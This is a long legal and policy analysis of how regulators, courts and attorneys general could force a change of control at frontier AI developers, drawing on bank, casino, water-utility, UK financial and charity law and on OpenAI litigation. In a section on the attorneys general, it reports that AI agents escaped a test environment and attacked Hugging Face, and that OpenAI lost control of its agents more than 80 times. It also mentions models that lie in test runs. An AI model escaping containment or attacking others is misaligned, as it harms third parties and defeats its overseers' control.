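### How far the AI proposals go

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early case for licensing. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper suggested that governments might require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one. The licence could apply to either the activity or the company, and a regulator could revoke it for egregious breaches. The paper also cited the US Securities and Exchange Commission's power to bar people from serving as directors or officers of listed companies.

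Neither power takes away anyone's shares. A barred founder with most of the votes could still choose the directors. A company without a licence would still belong to its owners, though they might have to sell it to someone who could get one. The possibility of a forced sale is an inference from how casino regulation works, and Anderljung and colleagues do not propose it. They thought only the highest-risk activities would justify licensing.

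Licensing a company makes more sense if the company is the right thing to regulate, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that it is. The paper proposes applying the law to developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year, instead of to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Rules about models miss some dangers, such as a developer guarding a powerful algorithm badly or secretly abolishing an internal check on its own decisions.

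Those are failures of management, so a regulator with this remit could reasonably ask who the managers answer to. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not suggest this. They list possible duties, from disclosure to the constant inspection and operating licences required in nuclear power, but endorse no particular set. They mention tests of common control only as a way to catch a developer that splits its spending among several companies to stay under the threshold.

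The plans with the most political support in 2026 copy FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervision. Thomas proposed an AI version in April. By late July, Google had adopted the structure, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for an industry-funded body of this kind. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC.

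Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of these plans. His April article allowed for barring a laboratory from operating in extreme cases. The more detailed July design includes extra testing, closer monitoring, suspension of a model and substantial fines, but no such bar. Its closest equivalent to a fitness test is a suggestion that the safety officers who sign off evaluations, but not the owners, could need a personal licence.

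A brokerage firm has to apply for FINRA's approval when a change in ownership gives one person 25% or more of the firm. A legislature that copied FINRA completely would get this check on new controllers, which Thomas's design leaves out.

### Banks: votes lost for misconduct

American bank law can act on a controller when they arrive, when they misbehave and when the bank runs short of capital.

Someone who wants control of an insured bank must give its regulator at least 60 days' written notice, according to *Notice of Acquisition of Control* (2019), a manual from the FDIC, the agency that insures deposits. The regulator can refuse on several grounds, including the buyer's competence, experience or integrity. The statute, as it appears in the FDIC's compilation, lets the regulator extend the wait three times, to 180 days in all. Under the OCC's *12 C.F.R. Subpart H—Change in Bank Control*,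 the procedure for national banks, the OCC notifies a refused buyer in writing within three days, and the buyer can request a hearing.

The U.S. Code defines control broadly for companies that own banks. A company has control if it holds at least 25% of the votes in any class of shares, if it can elect a majority of the board, or if the Federal Reserve finds, after a hearing, that it has a controlling influence. This definition would identify AI controllers much better than New York's disclosure register. The first test would cover Anthropic's Trust and Founder LLC, each with a single share, and the second would cover the OpenAI Foundation.

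Misconduct can cost a controller their votes under section 1818(e) of title 12 of the U.S. Code. The section applies to any "institution-affiliated party", a term whose definition, quoted in a post on BankersOnline, includes a controlling stockholder but not a bank holding company. The regulator has to establish three things:

- The person broke a law, a final order, a written condition or a written agreement with the regulator, took part in an unsafe practice, or breached a fiduciary duty.
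- As a result, the bank lost money or probably will, its depositors' interests suffered or could suffer, or the person gained.
- The conduct involved personal dishonesty, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety or soundness.

The regulator serves a notice that states the facts and schedules a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days later. Failure to appear counts as consent to the order. If the regulator finds the grounds proved, the order takes effect 30 days after service. The regulator can suspend the person immediately if the bank or its depositors need protection. The person then has ten days to ask a federal court for a stay.

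Someone under such an order cannot hold office at the bank, vote other people's proxies or vote for a director. For an individual, the ban covers the whole industry. A controlling shareholder does not have to sell their shares but loses the use of the votes, so the remaining shareholders choose the board. Without a sale, there are no proceeds to divide and no buyer for the regulator to vet.

The list of misconduct is the most useful part for AI, because Congress has already made breaking a written agreement with a regulator a possible ground for taking away a shareholder's votes. But a breach alone is not enough, and the regulator must also prove the other two elements. If a statute applied the same three-part test to the release of xAI's coding model, the regulator could prove the breach from xAI's own figures and might argue that the controller gained from the sales. It would struggle to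 prove dishonesty or disregard, because xAI published the model's dishonesty rate and had an argument that the risk was low. A controller would probably not lose their votes over one such release, but might over a second that followed a direct order to stop.

Section 1831o of the U.S. Code applies to banks that run short of capital. If the shortage is significant, the regulator must take at least one of several actions. It can make the bank sell new voting shares, hold a new board election or dismiss directors. It can also order a parent company to give up the bank if the regulator judges that this would improve the bank's finances and prospects. If capital falls to the critical level, the regulator must appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless it documents why another course would be better.

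The owners' main chance to contest a receivership comes afterwards, in court. The receiver usually transfers the bank's business to another bank and pays depositors and other creditors before shareholders, who tend to get nothing. The U.S. Code forbids using deposit insurance money to benefit shareholders.

Misconduct has a limited role in this section of the statute. After a hearing, the regulator can treat an unsafe bank as if its capital were one category worse, which is not enough to force the sale of a well-capitalised bank. A separate provision on receiverships does list misconduct among its grounds, including the wilful violation of a final order. AI law might copy the deadline, which requires the regulator to act or explain itself in writing within 90 days. This partly solves the Credit Suisse problem, but AI has no measure like a capital ratio to trigger such a deadline.

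### The Tropicana

New Jersey's casino regulator has removed an unfit owner from a large business and overseen its transfer to a new one. In January 2007 Columbia Sussex, a hotel company controlled by William Yung, bought the Tropicana casino in Atlantic City as part of a deal worth about $2.75 billion. State law allowed the company to take over under an interim authorisation while the Casino Control Commission investigated. To get a full licence, the buyers had to prove their good character, financial stability and business ability by clear and convincing evidence.

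After a hearing, the Commission turned them down in December 2007. Columbia Sussex had cut hundreds of jobs, and complaints about the state of the casino had followed. The company had also failed to set up the independent audit committee the rules required. A state appeal court upheld the decision in 2008.

A casino without a licence would normally have to close. To avoid this, New Jersey law let the Commission appoint a conservator to take title to the casino's property, keep the business running and sell it, with the Commission's approval, to a buyer qualified to hold a licence. The Commission chose Gary Stein, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court.

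The law does not confiscate the owner's investment. The former owner is entitled to a fair return from any earnings during the conservatorship and to whatever is left of the sale price after the conservator has dealt with debts and the state's claims. But a buyer that takes over on an interim basis and then fails the test can recover no more than it paid, and any surplus goes to the state.

There was no surplus in this case. The refusal helped push the casino's parent company into default, and the parent filed for bankruptcy in May 2008. Stein looked for a buyer through the worst of the financial crisis, while the Commission repeatedly extended his deadline. In June 2009 a bankruptcy court approved a $200 million bid by lenders led by the investor Carl Icahn, who paid by cancelling debt rather than in cash. They took control in March 2010, about 27 months after the Commission's decision.

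The Tropicana stayed open throughout, which is the best evidence in this section that a regulator can remove a controller without destroying the business. Nobody can say how much the sanction contributed to the low price, because casino values collapsed everywhere in those years. The 27-month delay would matter more in AI, because a developer could train several generations of models in that time. A conservator could let a casino run much as before, but a conservator of an AI developer would have to decide whether to train and release the next model.

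### Water companies: moving the business instead of the shares

Section 24 of Britain's Water Industry Act 1991 lets the High Court put a water company into special administration without judging its owner. The grounds include insolvency and a breach of a principal duty or an enforcement order that is serious enough to make it "inappropriate for the company to continue to hold its appointment". The appointment is in effect the company's licence, and the principal duties are to maintain the water supply and the sewers.

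Only the government, or the water regulator with the government's consent, can petition for the order, and the company can oppose it in court. If the judge agrees, an administrator takes over from the directors and keeps the service running. In a case of serious breach, the purpose is to transfer as much of the business as necessary to another company, which must obtain its own appointment. The administrator must also protect creditors' and shareholders' interests. The sale price goes to the old company, whose creditors are paid before its shareholders. The shareholders keep their shares, but the company may have nothing left.

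A court could treat a frontier developer in the same way, by moving its models, staff and computing contracts to a new company. That would avoid most of the complications of dual-class shares, founders' special votes and mission trusts, since none of them would move with the business. The court also wouldn't need proof that any individual was dishonest. The drawback is that everything valuable has to be transferable, and researchers are harder to transfer than pipes because they can resign.

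Parliament created this power when it privatised the water industry in 1989. In the following 35 years, no court used it against a water company, despite many convictions for pollution.

### The British sequence, applied to a developer

The closest model for a forced change of control at a frontier developer is Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Anyone who decides to acquire 10% or more of the shares or votes in an authorised financial firm, or enough to have significant influence over its management, must notify the regulator first. The regulator has 60 working days to decide, not counting pauses for missing information. It considers the person's reputation and financial soundness, who will run the business, whether the firm can meet its regulatory requirements and any risk of money laundering. Sections 191A to 191C deal with existing controllers.

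Suppose Parliament required frontier developers to hold a licence and gave their regulator the same powers, with safety requirements in place of financial ones. Fenwick AI, an invented developer, is worth £100 billion. Its founder owns 15% of the equity in shares with ten votes each, which carry 63.8% of the votes. Fenwick's licence requires it to follow its safety framework, which forbids releasing any model that lies in more than 5% of test runs. Fenwick releases one that lies in 20%. The regulator orders it to withdraw the model, and the founder refuses.

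**Objection.** Under section 191A, the regulator can object to existing control if it reasonably believes the grounds for refusing a new controller apply. The founder's refusal is evidence about reputation and the firm's ability to meet its requirements. The regulator must also consider whether the founder's influence is likely to harm the firm's "sound and prudent management". The regulator sends a warning notice with its reasons, and the founder has at least 14 days to reply.

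**Freeze.** Once it has sent the warning notice, the regulator can issue a restriction notice under section 191B, which can suspend the votes on the founder's shares, block their dividends and void any transfer of them. The notice takes effect immediately if the regulator reasonably considers that necessary. Control of Fenwick has now changed, though the founder still owns the same shares. An investor with 10% of the equity had 4.3% of the votes before the freeze and now has 11.8% of the votes that can be cast. Under British company law, shareholders with 5% of the voting capital can call a meeting, and a simple majority of the votes cast there could replace the board.

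**Decision and appeal.** If the regulator still objects after considering the founder's reply, it issues a decision notice. The founder then has 28 days to take the case to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court, which can dismiss the challenge or send the decision back to the regulator with its findings. The founder can also challenge the restriction notice there. The objection becomes final only when these challenges are over.

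**Sale.** If the founder still holds the shares after that, section 191C lets the regulator ask the High Court to order "the sale of shares or the disposition of voting power". The court must take into account how much the founder could lawfully keep, which is a holding below 10% that gives no significant influence. If the remaining shares still carried ten votes each, the founder could keep only about 1.1% of the company and would have to sell nearly £14 billion of stock. If the court also made the founder give up the extra votes, which the phrase about voting power seems to allow, selling slightly more than £5 billion would be enough.

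The proceeds of the sale, minus its costs, are paid into court for whoever owned the shares, in this case the founder. Any buyer that would hold 10% or more of Fenwick must pass the same test that the founder failed.

The sequence aims to protect the public from an unsuitable controller, though letting Fenwick's founder leave with billions of pounds may seem too lenient as a punishment. Paying the founder also makes the power easier to defend against a complaint of confiscation, on which American constitutional law is much stricter than British law.

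The freeze is the strongest part of the British design and also the riskiest. It can take effect within days, whereas a court-ordered sale might take years, during which a model can do a lot of damage. But the freeze gives control to the other shareholders before any independent body has ruled on the objection. If those shareholders care more about revenue than the founder did, the new board might release the next model even sooner.

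### What an AI statute would have to add

Most of these powers depend on firms needing a licence. The British regulator can object to a controller only because the firm needs authorisation to do business. New York's register could be a starting point for licensing if the legislature let the office that runs it refuse or withdraw a filing. Present controllers would need different treatment, since they took over before any test existed. A statute could treat them as approved when it takes effect and let the regulator withdraw approval for later conduct.

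An AI statute would need to define "controller" more carefully than bank law does. Section 1818(e) is designed mainly for individuals and excludes bank holding companies from the people it covers. A statute that copied the bank definition unchanged could miss SpaceX, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust.

The second addition is a definition of breach that a court can apply. California's rule is too weak for this purpose because developers write and revise their own frameworks. A better trigger, borrowed from bank law, would be the violation of a final order or of a written condition that the regulator imposed. A statute could require the regulator to find a breach, order the developer to correct it, and then prove that the controller was responsible for the developer's failure to obey the order. It could also hold each release to the framework in force on the day of that release, whatever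 the company publishes later. Illinois's annual audits could supply some of the evidence.

The regulator would also have to set some of the thresholds itself, or the threat of removal would give developers more reason to write vague frameworks.

The law would also have to provide a vetted successor. A removal order under section 1818(e) does not name one. That does little harm at a bank with other qualified owners, but it could cause trouble at a developer whose only other large shareholders are its suppliers. New Jersey limits the sale to qualified buyers, and British law requires large buyers to seek approval. A statute for AI would need one of those rules, and another rule for the period before a sale. The simplest interim rule would forbid the company to train or release a more capable model without the regulator's consent until control is settled. If the controller removed is a mission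 guardian, new trustees with the same powers could take over.

### Fitness without a settled standard

One objection is that if nobody can say what a fit developer does, a regulator that removes an unfit controller is only enforcing its own opinion. AI regulators have no equivalent of bank examiners' capital rules and long experience of failed banks, and experts disagree about what a safe release looks like. Anderljung and colleagues described safety standards for frontier models as nascent in 2023. Thomas still calls training compute, the usual threshold for deciding which developers to cover, an imprecise measure of what a model can do.

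Fitness tests mostly measure honesty, competence and willingness to obey rules, rather than technical judgement, as the objection assumes. New Jersey could establish that the Tropicana had no independent audit committee without deciding what makes gambling safe. To remove someone under American bank law, a regulator must show dishonesty or disregard for safety. A regulator could look for either at a frontier developer now by asking whether the controller hid a test result, lied about an incident, disobeyed a final order or dismissed the people who reported a breach.

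That answers the objection for cases of bad faith but not for honest disputes about risk. When OpenAI and its critics disagreed over whether its framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, they were arguing about what the text meant and how dangerous the model was. A fitness test would not have helped settle either question, and no one should lose control of a company over an arguable reading of an ambiguous promise.

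The burden of proof matters more when the standard is vague. New Jersey placed it on casino owners, who could lose their casinos if the evidence about their fitness was uncertain. An American banking regulator has to prove its case against the person it wants to remove. The British regulator needs reasonable grounds, which is an easier test to meet. For AI, the American banking rule seems the safest of the three until standards improve, though it would let some unfit controllers stay. A looser rule would also make it easier to remove a controller for reasons unrelated to safety.

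## The case that courts and attorneys general already have the power

Every power in the Fenwick AI example depends on a statute that no American legislature has passed. OpenAI may be the one developer for which no new statute is needed, because a charity controls it and state attorneys general can already ask a court to intervene when a charity's directors neglect its purpose. Elon Musk asked a federal court to use its power over charities to remove Sam Altman, and campaigners have pressed two attorneys general to act. The idea that courts could use these powers to impose a change of control as the penalty for a broken safety commitment is again mostly an inference.

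Two broader powers could in theory apply to the other developers. A state can revoke a corporation's charter, and courts can use their equitable powers to order remedies other than damages when money would not right the wrong.

### Charity law and the OpenAI Foundation

A charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors, so the state's attorney general can sue them on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, is a Delaware corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". The Foundation appoints the company's board through its special shares, so anyone who could replace the Foundation's directors could indirectly replace the company's.

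The chocolate maker Hershey is a similar case. A charitable trust that funds a school holds most of Hershey's votes, and the trust's board chooses its own successors, much as the Foundation's does. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general won an injunction that stopped the trust from selling the company. In 2016, after investigating the board's conduct, the attorney general's office negotiated a settlement under which the trust kept control of Hershey but several long-serving board members left, which changed who exercised that control.

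New York's attorney general went further in 2020, suing to dissolve the National Rifle Association, the gun-rights group. A judge rejected dissolution in 2022 as disproportionate to the alleged wrongdoing. In 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, who had run the association for decades, had misused its money. The judge then barred him from any paid post there for ten years but refused to appoint an outside monitor.

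Both cases were largely about money and conflicts of interest. A claim that OpenAI's directors had neglected safety would be harder to prove, because a court would have to decide how a reasonable director weighs an uncertain danger.

The power to remove a charity's directors is also weaker in Delaware than in some other states. California's Corporations Code lets the attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's director for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties, and to bar the person from re-election. But that provision is written for charities incorporated in California, and OpenAI's charity is incorporated in Delaware.

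In Delaware, removing a director under section 225(c) of the General Corporation Law takes two court cases. A court must first have convicted the director of a felony connected with the job or found that the director was disloyal to the corporation. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can then remove the director if it finds bad faith and decides that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. The statute allows the corporation or its shareholders to apply but does not mention the attorney general, who would probably have to rely on the court's older and vaguer power over charities.

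California can supervise out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there. It is less certain that its courts could remove such a charity's directors, because under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs a company's relations with its directors. A 2025 petition to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that the doctrine did not apply to OpenAI, which is incorporated in Delaware. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) called the inapplicability "purported" and said that it complied fully with its legal obligations. The safest course would be for California and Delaware to act together, as they did that autumn.

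### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that plan under pressure from Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, and could proceed with the replacement only if neither objected. Jennings reviewed the matter for more than a year and hired an investment bank to help. In the end neither official objected, but each set conditions. Delaware's are in a statement of no objection, and California's are in a signed contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which neither party can terminate alone.

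Under the safety terms, directors of the for-profit company may not weigh shareholders' financial interests at all when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release and has a right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly get.

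None of these terms specifies when the committee must halt a model. OpenAI would plainly break the agreement if it abolished the committee's right of approval. But if the committee approved a reckless release, Bonta would have to argue that its members had breached their duties as directors of a charity. The contract's only general promise about risk is that OpenAI will keep taking measures to mitigate dangers "to teens and others" from AI development. OpenAI could claim to have kept that promise if it took some measures, however poor.

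The Foundation must give Bonta the 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the rights of its special shares. The notice does not count as filed unless it includes all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts to examine the transaction at the Foundation's expense. He has no veto, so if he disliked a transaction, he would have three weeks to persuade a judge to stop it. The agreement also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the controlling shares, so the board could lawfully do so if that were consistent with its charitable duties.

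The contract sets no fine for a breach and grants no power to dismiss anyone. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction both sides accept. A judge could order OpenAI to honor the agreement, for instance to restore the committee's authority. If OpenAI had given Bonta false information, he could also argue that his decision not to object no longer bound him, because he relied on that information when he made it and expressly reserved all his rights.

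Those reserved rights matter most for a forced change of control. The agreement preserves whatever power to replace the Foundation's directors already existed under charity law, but does not create a new one.

### Compliance after one year

The two boards have almost all the same members, and the easiest promise to check was that, within a year, at least one more person besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review published on the agreement's first anniversary, concedes that this met the requirement but points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards, including two finance executives who joined in July.

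Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had objected more broadly when the deal was announced, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is slightly too strong, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, but the dismissal lasted only days and does little to weaken Weissman's objection.

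The *Report Card* also faults OpenAI for removing references to safety from its mission statement and for dissolving four safety teams. It is reasonable to worry about these changes, but whether they would support a lawsuit is doubtful. OpenAI agreed to keep the mission as stated in its certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording elsewhere might not breach the agreement, which has no rule about internal teams. The *Report Card* says that the Foundation must staff and resource the safety committee properly, but no clause of the agreement directly requires this.

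The *Report Card*'s allegations about conflicts of interest may be more useful to an attorney general. It alleges that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company, about two months after the agreement, while Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. Holding a stake in a supplier is not disloyal in itself, so the legal question would be whether the directors disclosed their stakes and stayed out of the decision. But courts know how to judge disloyalty, and section 225(c) requires a finding of it. An attorney general who wanted new directors for safety reasons might therefore have a better chance if she sued over the current directors' stakes in Cerebras.

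### What the attorneys general have done since July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware Attorney General Jennings's department had also subpoenaed the company.

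Bonta sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, misled the public about those safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The complaint also says that OpenAI obstructed Bonta's investigation by withholding details, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

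This is close to an allegation of broken safety commitments, and Bonta could have brought it to court as a failure of the charity's directors, but he relied on other law. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition statute and its law of public nuisance, but neither charity law nor SB 53. According to the Associated Press, Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and that the civil penalty is $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. The total could be much larger if it counted misled customers instead.

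The suit could still lead to a change of control. Bonta named both the Foundation and the company as defendants, and he asks for "other equitable relief". Section 17203 of the unfair competition statute lets a court make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unlawful practice, "including the appointment of a receiver". A receiver could run part or all of OpenAI until the practice stopped. Neither the Associated Press nor Engadget lists a receiver among Bonta's requests, and a judge would almost certainly try an injunction first. A court might consider a receiver if OpenAI lost the case and then disobeyed the injunction.

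### *Musk v. OpenAI*

The fullest attempt to use charity law to change who runs a frontier developer came from a competitor, Elon Musk. He co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, arguing that his donations had created a charitable trust and that they breached it by turning a nonprofit research laboratory into a business for private gain. He accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI answered that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his control and was suing to hold back a rival to his company xAI.

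By the spring of 2026 he wanted the court to do four things:

- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board;
- remove Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company;
- undo the conversion to a for-profit structure;
- make OpenAI and Microsoft give up gains that his expert put as high as $134 billion.

Shortly before the trial, Musk said the money should go to OpenAI's charity, not to him. Together these orders would have forced out OpenAI's management and restored something like its original structure, though the Foundation would still have appointed the company's board.

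Bonta had declined to join the case in 2025, saying he did not see how it served the public interest. That left a private donor trying to do what is normally the attorney general's job. Courts allow this only in limited circumstances, partly to protect charities from disappointed donors. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial anyway.

Musk's lawsuit failed because he filed it too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, reconstructs the outcome from the court papers. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline for both the charitable trust claim and a related claim for unjust enrichment. The verdict form required jurors to stop if they found that he had missed it, so they never considered whether OpenAI had breached a trust or Microsoft had helped. Because the claims were equitable, the jury was only advisory and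 the decision belonged to the judge, who adopted the verdict on 20 May.

So the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, whether Musk's donations had created a trust, or whether a judge could remove Altman at a donor's request. Claims about competition and false advertising are still pending, as are OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and xAI. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about the competition claims, given the "fierce competition" in the industry. She has also appointed a mediator who could try to settle the whole dispute.

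An appeal would normally have to wait until those claims are finished. On 19 May Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. According to Mondaq, by mid-August the judge had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Neither step appears to have been reported since, as of December 2026.

The verdict would bind an attorney general much less than it binds Musk. Under section 12596 of California's Government Code, the attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. A claim about OpenAI's first for-profit subsidiary, created in 2019, could be brought until 2029, and one about the 2025 restructuring until 2035. OpenAI could object that Bonta accepted the restructuring, which would be a serious defence if he challenged the structure itself but a weak one if he sued over the directors' later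 conduct.

### Revoking a charter

Delaware's attorney general has a more drastic option that does not depend on charity law. Section 284 of the General Corporation Law allows the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. The attorney general brings the case, on her own initiative or at the request of someone with a proper interest. If she wins, the court can appoint trustees or receivers to wind up the corporation and distribute its assets.

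Public Citizen's complaint about OpenAI fits these words fairly well. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that the combined enterprise has clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, regardless of the nonprofit's formal control. The letter asked the two officials to reject the plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. But if the nonprofit existed only to serve the business, it would be misusing a charter granted for charitable work, and section 284 would be a natural way to address that misuse.

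The effect of revoking a charter would depend on whose charter it was. Revoking the company's would break up OpenAI, while revoking the nonprofit's could leave the business running. Courts generally direct a dissolved charity's assets to another charity with a similar purpose, so a new charity with court-approved directors could receive the controlling shares if their terms allowed a transfer. That would be a forced change of control, arguably tidier than suing each director. No one seems to have proposed it in this form, and OpenAI would point out that Jennings approved the present structure only a year ago.

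States very rarely revoke charters for wrongdoing. Hall (2026), in *Quo Warranto in the Aftermath of Loper Bright*, calls the remedy "long underused and forgotten". *Quo warranto*, Latin for "by what authority", is the old name for a state's action to revoke a charter. Hall attributes its decline to the growth of federal regulation in the 1930s and 1940s, which took over disciplining large companies. Legal scholars were calling for its revival as early as 1936. Hall thinks it should be revived now because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision weakened federal agencies by ending courts' deference to their reading of the law. He searched more than 3,000 documents citing that decision and found only ten that mentioned quo warranto, nine of which concerned public offices.

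Hall's model for modern use is milder than revocation. He praises a 2017 court order against Volkswagen, which had cheated on emissions tests, as an outline for quo warranto remedies. The order included a judgment of about $4 billion and required Volkswagen to track down affected customers, but it left the company's controlling families in control.

An older case shows that a state can use the action to challenge who controls a company without dissolving it. Ohio's attorney general asked the state's Supreme Court to revoke the charter of the Standard Oil Company of Ohio, whose shareholders had handed their shares to a group of trustees led by John D. Rockefeller. In 1892 the court held that it was too late to revoke the charter but ordered the company to leave the trust. The trustees lost their formal control, but Rockefeller and his associates still owned most of the shares, and by the end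 of the decade they had reorganised the business under a New Jersey holding company.

The remedy is rare but still available. In 2025 the Texas Supreme Court allowed the state's attorney general to pursue a quo warranto case against Annunciation House, a charity that shelters migrants in El Paso. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas corporation, so the attorney general could in principle bring a similar case against it. The attorney general would have to show serious abuse, and releasing one coding model that exceeded a dishonesty threshold would fall far short of that.

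### Sales, surrendered votes and reinstatement

Courts can also transfer control of a company while it keeps operating. Delaware's Court of Chancery did this at TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, could not agree on anything important. Elting owned half the shares, and Shawe and his mother owned the rest. Section 226 of the state's corporation law lets the court appoint a custodian when shareholders are too divided to elect directors, or when a divided board threatens the business with irreparable injury. In 2015 the court appointed a custodian and ordered him to sell the company over Shawe's objection. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017. The custodian sold the company to Shawe, who paid $385 million for Elting's half in 2018.

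TransPerfect shows that an American court can order the sale of a solvent company against an owner's will. But the court ordered that sale because the owners were deadlocked, and the people who control frontier developers are well placed to avoid deadlock, since a founder with 61% of the votes, for example, can outvote all the other shareholders.

The best American precedent for taking away a founder's votes is the SEC's settlement with Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. In March 2018 the SEC accused her of raising more than $700 million by deceiving investors about what the company's technology could do. Without admitting the allegations, Holmes gave up voting control by converting her high-vote shares to ordinary ones, returned 18.9 million shares, paid $500,000 and accepted a ten-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a listed company. The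 change of control was forced, because she signed under threat of a lawsuit, and it involved no licensing statute.

The SEC's 2018 settlement with Elizabeth Holmes made her give up voting control of Theranos, and the agency could seek the same from an AI founder who deceived investors about safety. It would have to show a false statement that mattered to investors, and breaking a safety commitment does not always involve one. xAI's own documentation showed its breach, so an investor who read it was not deceived. The SEC would have a much stronger case against a founder who hid a failed safety test before a share offering. Theranos was also close to collapse when Holmes settled and dissolved that September, so the votes she surrendered were worth very little. In the same year the SEC settled with Elon Musk over his tweets about taking Tesla private. He had to give up the chairmanship for three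 years but stayed on as chief executive and largest shareholder.

In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, decided in March 2026, the Court of Chancery enforced a contract that had promised managers control of their studio. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio, Unknown Worlds, in 2021 for $500 million, plus up to $250 million if its games sold well. The contract left the existing managers in charge of operations and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for good cause. In July 2025, as the studio was preparing a game that could trigger the extra payment, Krafton dismissed the chief executive, Ted Gill, and the two founders. The court found that Krafton had no good cause, ordered it to reinstate Gill with authority over the studio, and extended the period for earning the extra payment.

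*Krafton* suggests that if OpenAI broke its agreement with California by taking away the safety committee's right of approval, a court could probably restore that right instead of estimating damages, though the Delaware ruling would not bind a Californian judge. The ruling would not help an attorney general obtain an arrangement that the contract never promised.

| Route | Who can start it | Developers within reach | Who would have control afterwards |
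|---|---|---|---|
| Charity law | Attorney general of Delaware, perhaps of California | OpenAI | The Foundation, with new directors |
| Charter revocation | Attorney general of the state of incorporation | All five, for serious abuse | A new charity, or whoever acquires the assets |
| Custodian for deadlock | Usually shareholders | In practice none, while a controller can outvote the rest | The custodian, then a buyer |
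| Settlement over securities fraud | SEC | Any that deceived investors; no individual at OpenAI has controlling votes to surrender | The remaining shareholders |
| Order to perform a contract | A party to the contract | OpenAI, through the California agreement | Whoever the contract names |
| Receiver for unfair competition | Attorney general of California | Any that breaks the statute in California | The receiver, temporarily |

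Anthropic's Trust exists for the benefit of humanity, but Anthropic set it up as a purpose trust and said in 2023 that the company and sufficiently large long-term shareholders could enforce it. An attorney general might argue that charity law applies to the Trust too, because a purpose so broad is charitable whatever the label, but no court has ruled on this.

### Why courts might still refuse

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but that status gives the public no way to enforce their promises. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company affects them, and only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue. At OpenAI, which is still private, that minimum is 2%, or almost $15 billion of stock at the valuation of early 2026. Suits over the directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests against those of others have been very rare since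 Delaware created this type of company in 2013.

Few holders at OpenAI could meet that threshold. Microsoft could, but it makes money when OpenAI grows. The Foundation could too, and it is the only holder with a legal duty to care about the mission, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the board they would have to accuse in a lawsuit.

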